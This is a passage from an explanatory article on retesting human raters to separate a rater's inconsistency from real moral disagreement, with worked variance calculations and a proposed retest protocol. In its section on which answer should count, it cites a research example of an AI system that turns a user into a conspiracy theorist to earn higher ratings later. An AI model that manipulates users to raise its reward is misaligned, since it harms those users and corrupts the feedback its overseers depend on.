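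Participants matched themselves only about 6 points more often than they matched other people, which Boerstler and colleagues find surprising. The true difference is probably larger, because the two figures are based on different amounts of data. The models used to compare different participants each drew on up to ten sessions of answers, while those used to compare one participant's sessions each drew on a single session. More data makes a model more precise, which raises the match between different people.

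Keswani, Cousins and colleagues use their own measure, model stability, which is a kappa for the predictions of the models from two sessions. Model stability declined slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

They then divided participants at the median of response stability, which covers the repeated pairs, and at the median of model stability:

| Repeated choices | Session models | People | Use of patient features over time |
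|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features, with more reliance on the main one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features at first, then fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features, with changing importance |

The researchers suggest that the four groups changed their preferences in different ways. Guessing could be a simpler explanation for the last row. A model fitted to 60 guesses will pick up accidental links with several features, and different links in the next session, so a guesser would seem to use many features and to keep changing their importance. The group in that row also answered faster than the people whose choices were unstable but whose session models were stable, which is consistent with less careful answers.

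Two of the measures also need careful interpretation because they are totals across sessions. The researchers report that changes in feature importance rose strongly across sessions in the least stable group, with a correlation of 0.74. But this measure is a running total of squared changes, so it can never fall. The total used to sort people by model stability has more terms for someone who attended five sessions than for someone who attended three. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, people with poor attendance were more likely to count as unstable.

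Choices were harder to predict for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The difference in error rate was 16 percentage points for a Bradley-Terry model trained on each person's own choices and 5 points for a GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices. Despite its smaller difference, the GPT-2 model made more errors than the Bradley-Terry model in every group. Some of the 16-point difference is unavoidable, because if someone makes their usual choice 80% of the time, no model can predict their choices with more than 80% accuracy.

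In the least stable group, prediction errors also increased in three of four comparisons as more questions separated the training session from the test. Slips at a constant rate wouldn't cause this increase, so it is some of the best evidence that people's way of deciding drifted. Growing carelessness could also cause it, by making later answers harder to predict. Training a model on late answers and testing it on early ones would help to tell the two explanations apart. The model should do about as badly as one trained on early answers and tested on late ones if people's values had changed, but better if people had become careless.

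### Learning, simplification and fatigue

A participant might weigh waiting time, dependents and years gained in the first session, but by the fifth look only at years gained. They may have learned after many comparisons that years gained matters most to them, settled on a shortcut that gives nearly the same answers with less effort, or grown tired of the survey. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that all three explanations would produce the same choices, and call for richer data on people's reasons.

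In a closing questionnaire, participants who completed all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. The mismatch between these scores and the features that explained their choices was largest in the groups with stable choices. Participants in those groups claimed to use more features than their choices revealed. If they sincerely thought the other features mattered, their simpler choices left out part of their values. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

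Interviews can reveal changes that a record of choices misses. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 members of the US public to explain their kidney allocation choices aloud. While explaining, four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then noticed that the ability to work might indicate a patient's quality of life after the transplant. If this person then chose differently on a retest, the result would not show that they had a reason for the change.

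Six of the 20 participants were unsure of some of their judgments, and several wanted more information. Two said that child dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. A rater who isn't told the children's ages may picture a toddler the first time and a teenager the second, and choose differently while applying the same principle. The developer could prevent this change, which isn't due to learning or fatigue, by stating the ages.

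Half of the interviewees also used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. One treated having one dependent and having two as equivalent, because losing a parent is terrible in either case. Another decided that the main features of a difficult pair cancelled out, and chose the patient who had waited longest. For such people, a weighted-sum model may wrongly predict which pairs they find hard to decide.

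The interviews have their own bias, since asking people for their reasons can itself change their minds. People can also invent explanations, as raters did when they defended chatbot answers they had rejected. The four people out of 20 show that reasoned changes occur, but they are little evidence of how common such changes are among ordinary labels.

### Which answer should count

Suppose a rater is asked in five sessions which of two patients should get a kidney. The rater chooses the patient with more years to gain in the first two sessions and the patient with a dependent in the last three. A developer who wants an AI system to reflect this person's values could follow the first answers, the latest ones, an average, or whatever the person decides after reviewing the conflict.

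If later answers came from fatigue, the first answers best represent the rater's preferences. A rater who considers all the features in the first session but skims by the fifth has given more thought to the earlier choices. First answers can also express a commitment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks for fast food anyway. An assistant that always obeyed her latest request would be useless for her original purpose.

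Relying on people's first answers can keep them in views they would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences. If the user approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

Following a person's latest answers respects what they think now and takes account of anything they have learned. This makes sense when people form their preferences through practice, and some training methods already give recent choices more weight. However, the change may come from fatigue, or an AI system may have caused it. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He strongly dislikes the first steps, but once he has changed, he rates the same content highly. A system that maximises his ratings as he gives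 them will accept low ratings early on to get high ratings later. Such influence is possible for moral choices too, since Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which feedback affected people's kidney decisions.

Averaging a rater's answers works best if their view is steady and the changes are mistakes. A rater who makes their usual choice 80% of the time will make it in at least two of three presentations about 90% of the time. The developer can also keep the proportions and train on a 60% preference for the patient with a dependent, which at least records that the rater was divided. But if the rater really changed their mind after the second of five sessions, the average describes a weak preference that they never held, because they firmly favored one patient before the change and the other after it.

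The remaining option is to show the rater their conflicting answers and ask which one they now endorse, and why. Only this option collects evidence about why the answer changed. The rater might say that they overlooked the dependent at first, that they had stopped reading carefully, or that they can't decide. But they may also feel pressure to appear consistent, or defend whichever answer the screen presents as their latest. The answer they endorse could also change again, so the developer would need to retest it after a further delay.

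No option is best for every reason that people's choices change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define what an AI system should aim for when preferences change, and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. When a developer has only people's choices to go on, averaging them is the most defensible default because it doesn't assume that either the earlier or the later answers were better. That may be good enough for a minor question of tone. Boerstler and colleagues argue that 80% to 90% stability is not enough for decisions as serious as who gets a kidney. For those decisions, a considered judgment is worth the extra effort.

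Repeating pairs need not add much work, because only contradictory answers require a review. If a developer repeated 100 divisive pairs once and raters contradicted themselves as often as in Study Two, about 20 pairs would need a follow-up question.

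## How to separate a rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters

Separating a rater's inconsistency from disagreement between raters takes a second round of labels, in which the same people judge the same items again. If raters disagree with one another much more often than they change their own labels, most of the disagreement is stable. If the two rates are nearly equal, most of it comes from inconsistency. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and 1970s, provides a way to calculate how much each source contributes.

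### Splitting the variance

The theory treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + momentary effect

The invented harm ratings that illustrated the ICC had an item variance of 300, a rater variance of 200 and a residual variance of 500. When each rater scores each prompt once, the residual mixes the rater's lasting reaction to that prompt with whatever affected the rater that day. A second round of ratings on the same prompts separates the two. The within-rater variance is half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores for the same prompt, because both scores contain momentary variation. If the squared differences average 400, the within-rater variance is 200, and the remaining 300 of the residual is the rater-by-item variance, which reflects the lasting reactions.

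| Part | Variance | Meaning for a harm rating |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 300 | Raters share the view that some prompts are worse than others |
| Rater | 200 | Some people score everything more severely |
| Rater-by-item | 300 | A person reacts more strongly to certain prompts than their general severity would predict |
| Within-rater | 200 | The same person scores the same prompt differently on another day |

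Disagreement over values should mostly appear in the rater-by-item part. For example, someone who cares more than most people about animals will score prompts about pets higher than their general severity predicts. The rater part may reflect a stricter morality or only a habit of using the top of the scale. The within-rater part includes misclicks and preferences that a person constructs anew each time.

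### One kidney pair, step by step

When raters choose between two options, published summary figures can be enough to separate the two sources of variance. In the kidney retests, responses to one divisive pair, which Boerstler and colleagues call S2C2, split 52.9% to 47.1%. Average response stability was 86.4%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points. The researchers did not do the variance calculation below.

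1. Count a choice of patient A as 1 and a choice of patient B as 0. The total variance of a single choice is 0.529 × 0.471 = 0.249.
2. A participant with stability s has a within-rater variance of s × (1 − s). Its average over all participants is the mean stability, minus the square of the mean, minus the square of the standard deviation: 0.864 − 0.864² − 0.144² = 0.097.
3. This figure is slightly too low, because participants look steadier over a limited number of presentations than they really are. With 20 presentations each, the correction is to multiply by 20/19, which gives 0.102.
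4. The rest, 0.249 − 0.102 = 0.147, comes from stable differences between people. It makes up 0.147 / 0.249 = 0.59 of the total.

The same figures give two agreement rates. Two different people choose the same patient 1 − 2 × 0.249 = 50% of the time, and one person matches their own earlier choice 1 − 2 × 0.102 = 80% of the time. The stable share also follows directly from these rates:

stable share = (self-agreement − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others)

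If all participants had the same slight leaning towards patient A and otherwise chose at random, both rates would be 50% and the stable share would be 0. If everyone had a firm view, self-agreement would be 100% and the stable share would be 1. The result was 0.59, with a margin of error of about 0.1 for 52 participants. Some people missed sessions, but the share would still be 0.57 if everyone had seen the pair only ten times.

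The same steps give these results for the other divisive pairs in Study Two and for one of its easy pairs:

| Pair | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2C2, split 52.9% to 47.1% | 50% | 80% | 0.59 |
| Divisive pair, split 63.2% to 36.8% | 53% | 79% | 0.54 |
| Divisive pair, split 71.9% to 28.1% | 60% | 82% | 0.56 |
| Easy pair, split 99.2% to 0.8% | 98% | 98% | about 0 |

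On the easy pair, the few unpopular choices look like mistakes rather than sincere minority views. S2C2 was designed to divide people, so 0.59 describes a contested question, not moral labels in general.

### A lower share for offensive language

In the two-week retest by Abercrombie and colleagues, raters were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with other people. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier raters had disagreed strongly. The last column applies the formula above to their published rates:

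| Judgment | Two raters agree | One rater agrees with themselves | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a text is offensive | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.19 |
| Whether a text is positive, negative or objective | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.15 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.34 |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.18 |

Judging offensiveness is the closest of these tasks to moral labelling, and about four fifths of the variation in offensiveness ratings was within raters. With only 16 raters, the 6-point gap behind this estimate could easily be several points larger or smaller. Still, the contrast with the kidney pairs is large. The kidney participants saw the same six comparisons up to 20 times, which may have helped them settle on an answer, and the least committed people had probably dropped out. They also compared short tables, whereas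 the offensiveness raters judged comments, which can be sarcastic or refer to news the rater only half remembers.

The stable share from one dataset therefore should not be applied to another. A developer who assumed a share of 0.59 for offensiveness labels could mistake a great deal of inconsistency for minority opinion and preserve it.

### Correction for attenuation

Inconsistency lowers the correlation between two raters even when they hold the same views. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this effect, known as attenuation:

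corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of rater 1 × reliability of rater 2)

Suppose two raters' harm scores correlate at 0.40, and each rater's scores correlate at 0.64 with their own scores two weeks later. The correlation corrected for inconsistency is 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.63, so the raters would still order the prompts quite differently if both were perfectly consistent. If the retest correlations were only 0.42, the corrected correlation would be 0.95, and almost all of the apparent disagreement would come from inconsistency.

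The correction assumes that one rater's momentary errors are unrelated to the other's, that neither rater's views change between rounds, and that neither repeats answers from memory. Repeating answers from memory makes the retest correlations too high and the correction too small, while changes in views make the correction too large.

Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, report figures that break the formula. Their raters scored texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective), and two of them rescored 250 of the texts four months later. The two sets of new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at only 0.579 and 0.419 with the same raters' earlier scores. The corrected correlation would be:

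0.678 / √(0.579 × 0.419) = 1.38

The researchers chose most of the 250 texts because their first-round scores were far apart, so those scores were unusually erratic. The correlation between the two rounds therefore understates how reliable the second-round scores were.

### The disagreement deconvolution

Researchers can also correct the split itself. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimate how people would divide if each gave their primary label, the one they would choose most often if they judged the item many times without remembering earlier answers. The method needs p, the chance that a rater departs from the primary label. Two labels from one rater differ when exactly one of them is a departure, which happens at a rate of r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives:

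p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

With two possible labels, the corrected share for one of them is:

corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

Gordon and colleagues' main example is a set of 1.8 million online comments, published by Google's Jigsaw unit, that raters marked as toxic or not. It contains about 100,000 repeated labels, but few people labelled the same comment more than twice, so they pooled comments with similar splits. Where the split was about 60% to 40%, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.176. If six of ten raters call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65%.

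The correction modestly raised the score a classifier could reach. A classifier that always gives the majority's label had an AUROC of 0.697 on the raw labels and 0.734 on the corrected ones, where 1 is perfect. Even so, raters were not mostly consistent. For the comments that split 60% to 40%, the formula for the stable share gives only 0.39. On close questions, raters' departures from their usual labels largely cancel out, so frequent inconsistency can leave the overall split almost unchanged.

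Gordon and colleagues tested the method on comments that the same person had labelled at least three times, using each person's most frequent label as the standard. Correcting single labels brought a classifier's measured accuracy 27.4% closer to its accuracy against that standard, but most of the error remained.

One reason may be that the method gives every rater in a group of similar comments the same chance, p, of departing from the primary label. For S2C2, the formula converts 80% self-agreement into p = 0.115, but participants departed from their usual choice 13.6% of the time because a few of them were very inconsistent. The shared rate also affects comments on which no rater would change their answer. If ten people split six to four and would always repeat their answers, the method still reduces the minority from 40% to 35%.

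The method also assumes that each person has a primary label, but someone who answers at random has none. Gordon and colleagues add that a person who wavers between two labels might accept either, while their method counts a classifier as correct for only one of them.

For datasets without repeats, they suggest predicting each rater's labels from those of similar raters and counting a label as a departure when it doesn't match the prediction. They acknowledge that this works poorly for a rater who consistently disagrees in ways that no group shares. On a set of ratings of adult content, p was 0.054 when estimated from repeated labels and 0.226 when estimated from predictions. For moral labels, predictions are a poor substitute for a retest because they can make an unusual but firm conviction look like inconsistency.

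### Checking what a stable difference means

Raters who consistently disagree about harm may be interpreting the word "harmful" differently, which a retest can't detect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend tools for this problem, including differential item functioning analysis and interviews.

Differential item functioning occurs when people from different groups respond alike to the rest of a test but differently to one item. Suppose 70% of one group of raters and 30% of another label a prompt about objects used in self-harm "harmful", but each group gives that label to 40% of the other prompts. A difference in overall strictness can't explain the gap, so the prompt needs further review.

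The analysis shows where the two groups differ but not why. One group may care more about self-harm, or the groups may have understood "harmful" differently. The developer can test this by asking raters to judge separately how bad the worst outcome would be and how likely it is. If both groups now give the same answers, they probably interpreted "harmful" differently. If one group still considers the outcome worse, a difference in values becomes more plausible.

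Matching groups on overall scores can also hide a misunderstanding if one group reads "harmful" differently on every prompt, because that group's overall score shifts too. The method needs several prompts about the same kind of harm and enough raters in each group, so it suits large projects.

Written reasons can show how a rater understood an item. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) examined explanations for judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators who gave the same kind of explanation usually chose the same label. On moral items, the most useful cases may be those where raters give the same reason but choose different labels. If two raters both write that a prompt could help someone hurt themselves, but only one marks it harmful, they may share a concern but have different thresholds for harm.

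*VariErr NLI* (2024) used explanations to find errors in natural language inference labels. Annotators reviewed their own and their colleagues' labels and explanations. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that annotators rejected in their own work, and to 0.69 after review by colleagues. Some of the original variation was evidently error, since annotators rejected some of their own labels.

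Review by colleagues is riskier for moral labels. If a rater thinks mild physical discipline of pets is acceptable, colleagues might reject a sincere explanation because they find it repugnant. Agreement would then rise because the minority view had disappeared from the data. Self-review avoids this problem but can't catch every error.

An interviewer can also change one detail at a time, asking whether the prompt would still be harmful if a nurse had sent it, or if the same facts were in every library. The answers show whether a rater objects to the information itself or expects a particular person to misuse it. Interviews take too long for thousands of labels, so developers should reserve them for items on which raters repeatedly take opposite sides.

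### Raters who learn between rounds

A retest assumes that the rater changes little between rounds. Two recent studies show why this assumption is doubtful in a long labelling project.

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues about pressure on adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. On average, they kept only 65% of their original technique labels. Alpha was 0.442 for each person's agreement with themselves and about 0.32 for agreement between people.

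Some of the changes looked like refinement. Annotators replaced the vague label "liking" with more specific ones, became faster, and reported more certainty. Agreement rose slightly among experts, from 0.383 to 0.405, and stayed flat among the other annotators. Language models also performed slightly better with examples from the second round. With 30 examples, the overlap between a model's labels and the annotators' rose from 0.521 to 0.536.

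This suggests learning, but the researchers tested the models on labels from the middle of the project, after a session in which annotators could ask questions about the task. The first round of labels came before that session and the final round after it. The final labels may therefore have matched the test labels better because annotators had adopted the same conventions, whether or not those conventions were more accurate.

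Raters in the Estonian study also seemed to agree more in the second round, probably because of how that round's texts were chosen. Of the 250 texts, 220 were included because one rater's first score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Scores that are extreme partly by chance will usually be less extreme the next time, even if nobody has learned anything. On these texts, no pair of raters had correlated above 0.24 in the first round, while the two who returned correlated at 0.678 in the second. The same two had correlated at 0.627 over all 1,000 texts in the first round, so their second-round agreement was close to their usual level.

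Learning by raters is a particular problem for moral labels because developers have no answer key to check the later labels against. If raters come to adopt a company's definition of harm, their labels will become more consistent but drift away from the judgments of the product's users. That is fine for a developer who wants to apply company policy, but one who wants to record ordinary moral opinion should give new raters some of the same items and compare their labels with those of the experienced raters.

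### A retest protocol

Few labelling projects provide a good model. Of the 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found, more than half concerned machine translation. Fifteen contained too little information to determine the delay between rounds, and in most of the others, raters relabelled items in the same session. None of the research teams considered that a rater's inconsistency might be evidence of anything beyond the quality of the work.

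A developer should repeat a random sample of items to measure reliability across the whole dataset, and a separate sample of divisive items to study moral disagreement. If the developer repeats only divisive items, agreement will tend to rise in the second round for the same reason that affected the Estonian data. A few easy items help identify careless raters.

Two weeks is a reasonable default gap between labeling rounds, and Abercrombie and colleagues used it. They cite two studies that varied the delay, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, consistency fell as the delay grew. A third round helps to separate lasting changes from momentary ones.

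Answers should swap sides between rounds, as the patients did in the kidney studies, so that a rater who tends to pick whichever answer is on the left doesn't look consistent. The items should also be reshuffled, because earlier items may affect how a rater labels later ones. One Estonian rater suspected that a run of subjective texts had made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one.

To check whether memory raises self-agreement, the developer can ask raters after each repeated item whether they recognise it and whether they remember their answer. The Estonian raters recognised some texts, including a story about a house fire, but said they did not recall their scores. If self-agreement is much higher on items whose answers raters remember, the developer should report the other items separately.

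**Suspicious consistency.** A rater's two answers may also match because an AI system wrote both. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert reader labelled passages of three Sumerian myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The reader's labels agreed across rounds at a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, while language models' labels agreed at 0.50 to 0.85 across fresh sessions. Shvets proposes that unusually stable labels on such a task may indicate contamination by AI. A study of one reader of ancient myths is weak evidence for this, and people can be almost perfectly stable on easy moral choices, so a developer should treat high stability on hard items only as a reason to investigate.

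**Number of raters.** Suppose the developer expects self-agreement of about 80% and wants a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If all repeats were independent, the number needed would be:

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 246

Repeats from one person are not independent, because a careless rater is likely to contradict several earlier answers. If each rater repeats ten items and each rater's outcomes correlate at 0.1, the number of repeats needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 470, or 47 raters with ten repeats each. If they draw their items from a shared pool of 47, about ten people will repeat each item, so the repeats can also be used to compare raters.

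When two raters agree half the time, an error of 5 percentage points in self-agreement changes the stable share by 0.10. The design could easily distinguish a share of 0.2 from one of 0.6, although uncertainty about the agreement between raters adds some error. If each rater labels 200 items in all, the repeats add 5% to the work, which is the low end of the range Ghafouri and colleagues recommend.

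Two labels per person are enough to estimate the stable share for a group, but finding an individual's usual answer takes more labels. A developer who plans to build a separate model for each rater should therefore repeat the important items at least twice.

Only 16 of the 30 people who started the retest by Abercrombie and colleagues completed it. At that rate, a developer would need to recruit about 88 people to end up with 47. Comparing the first-round agreement of those who left with that of those who stayed helps show whether dropout has made the remaining sample unusually consistent.
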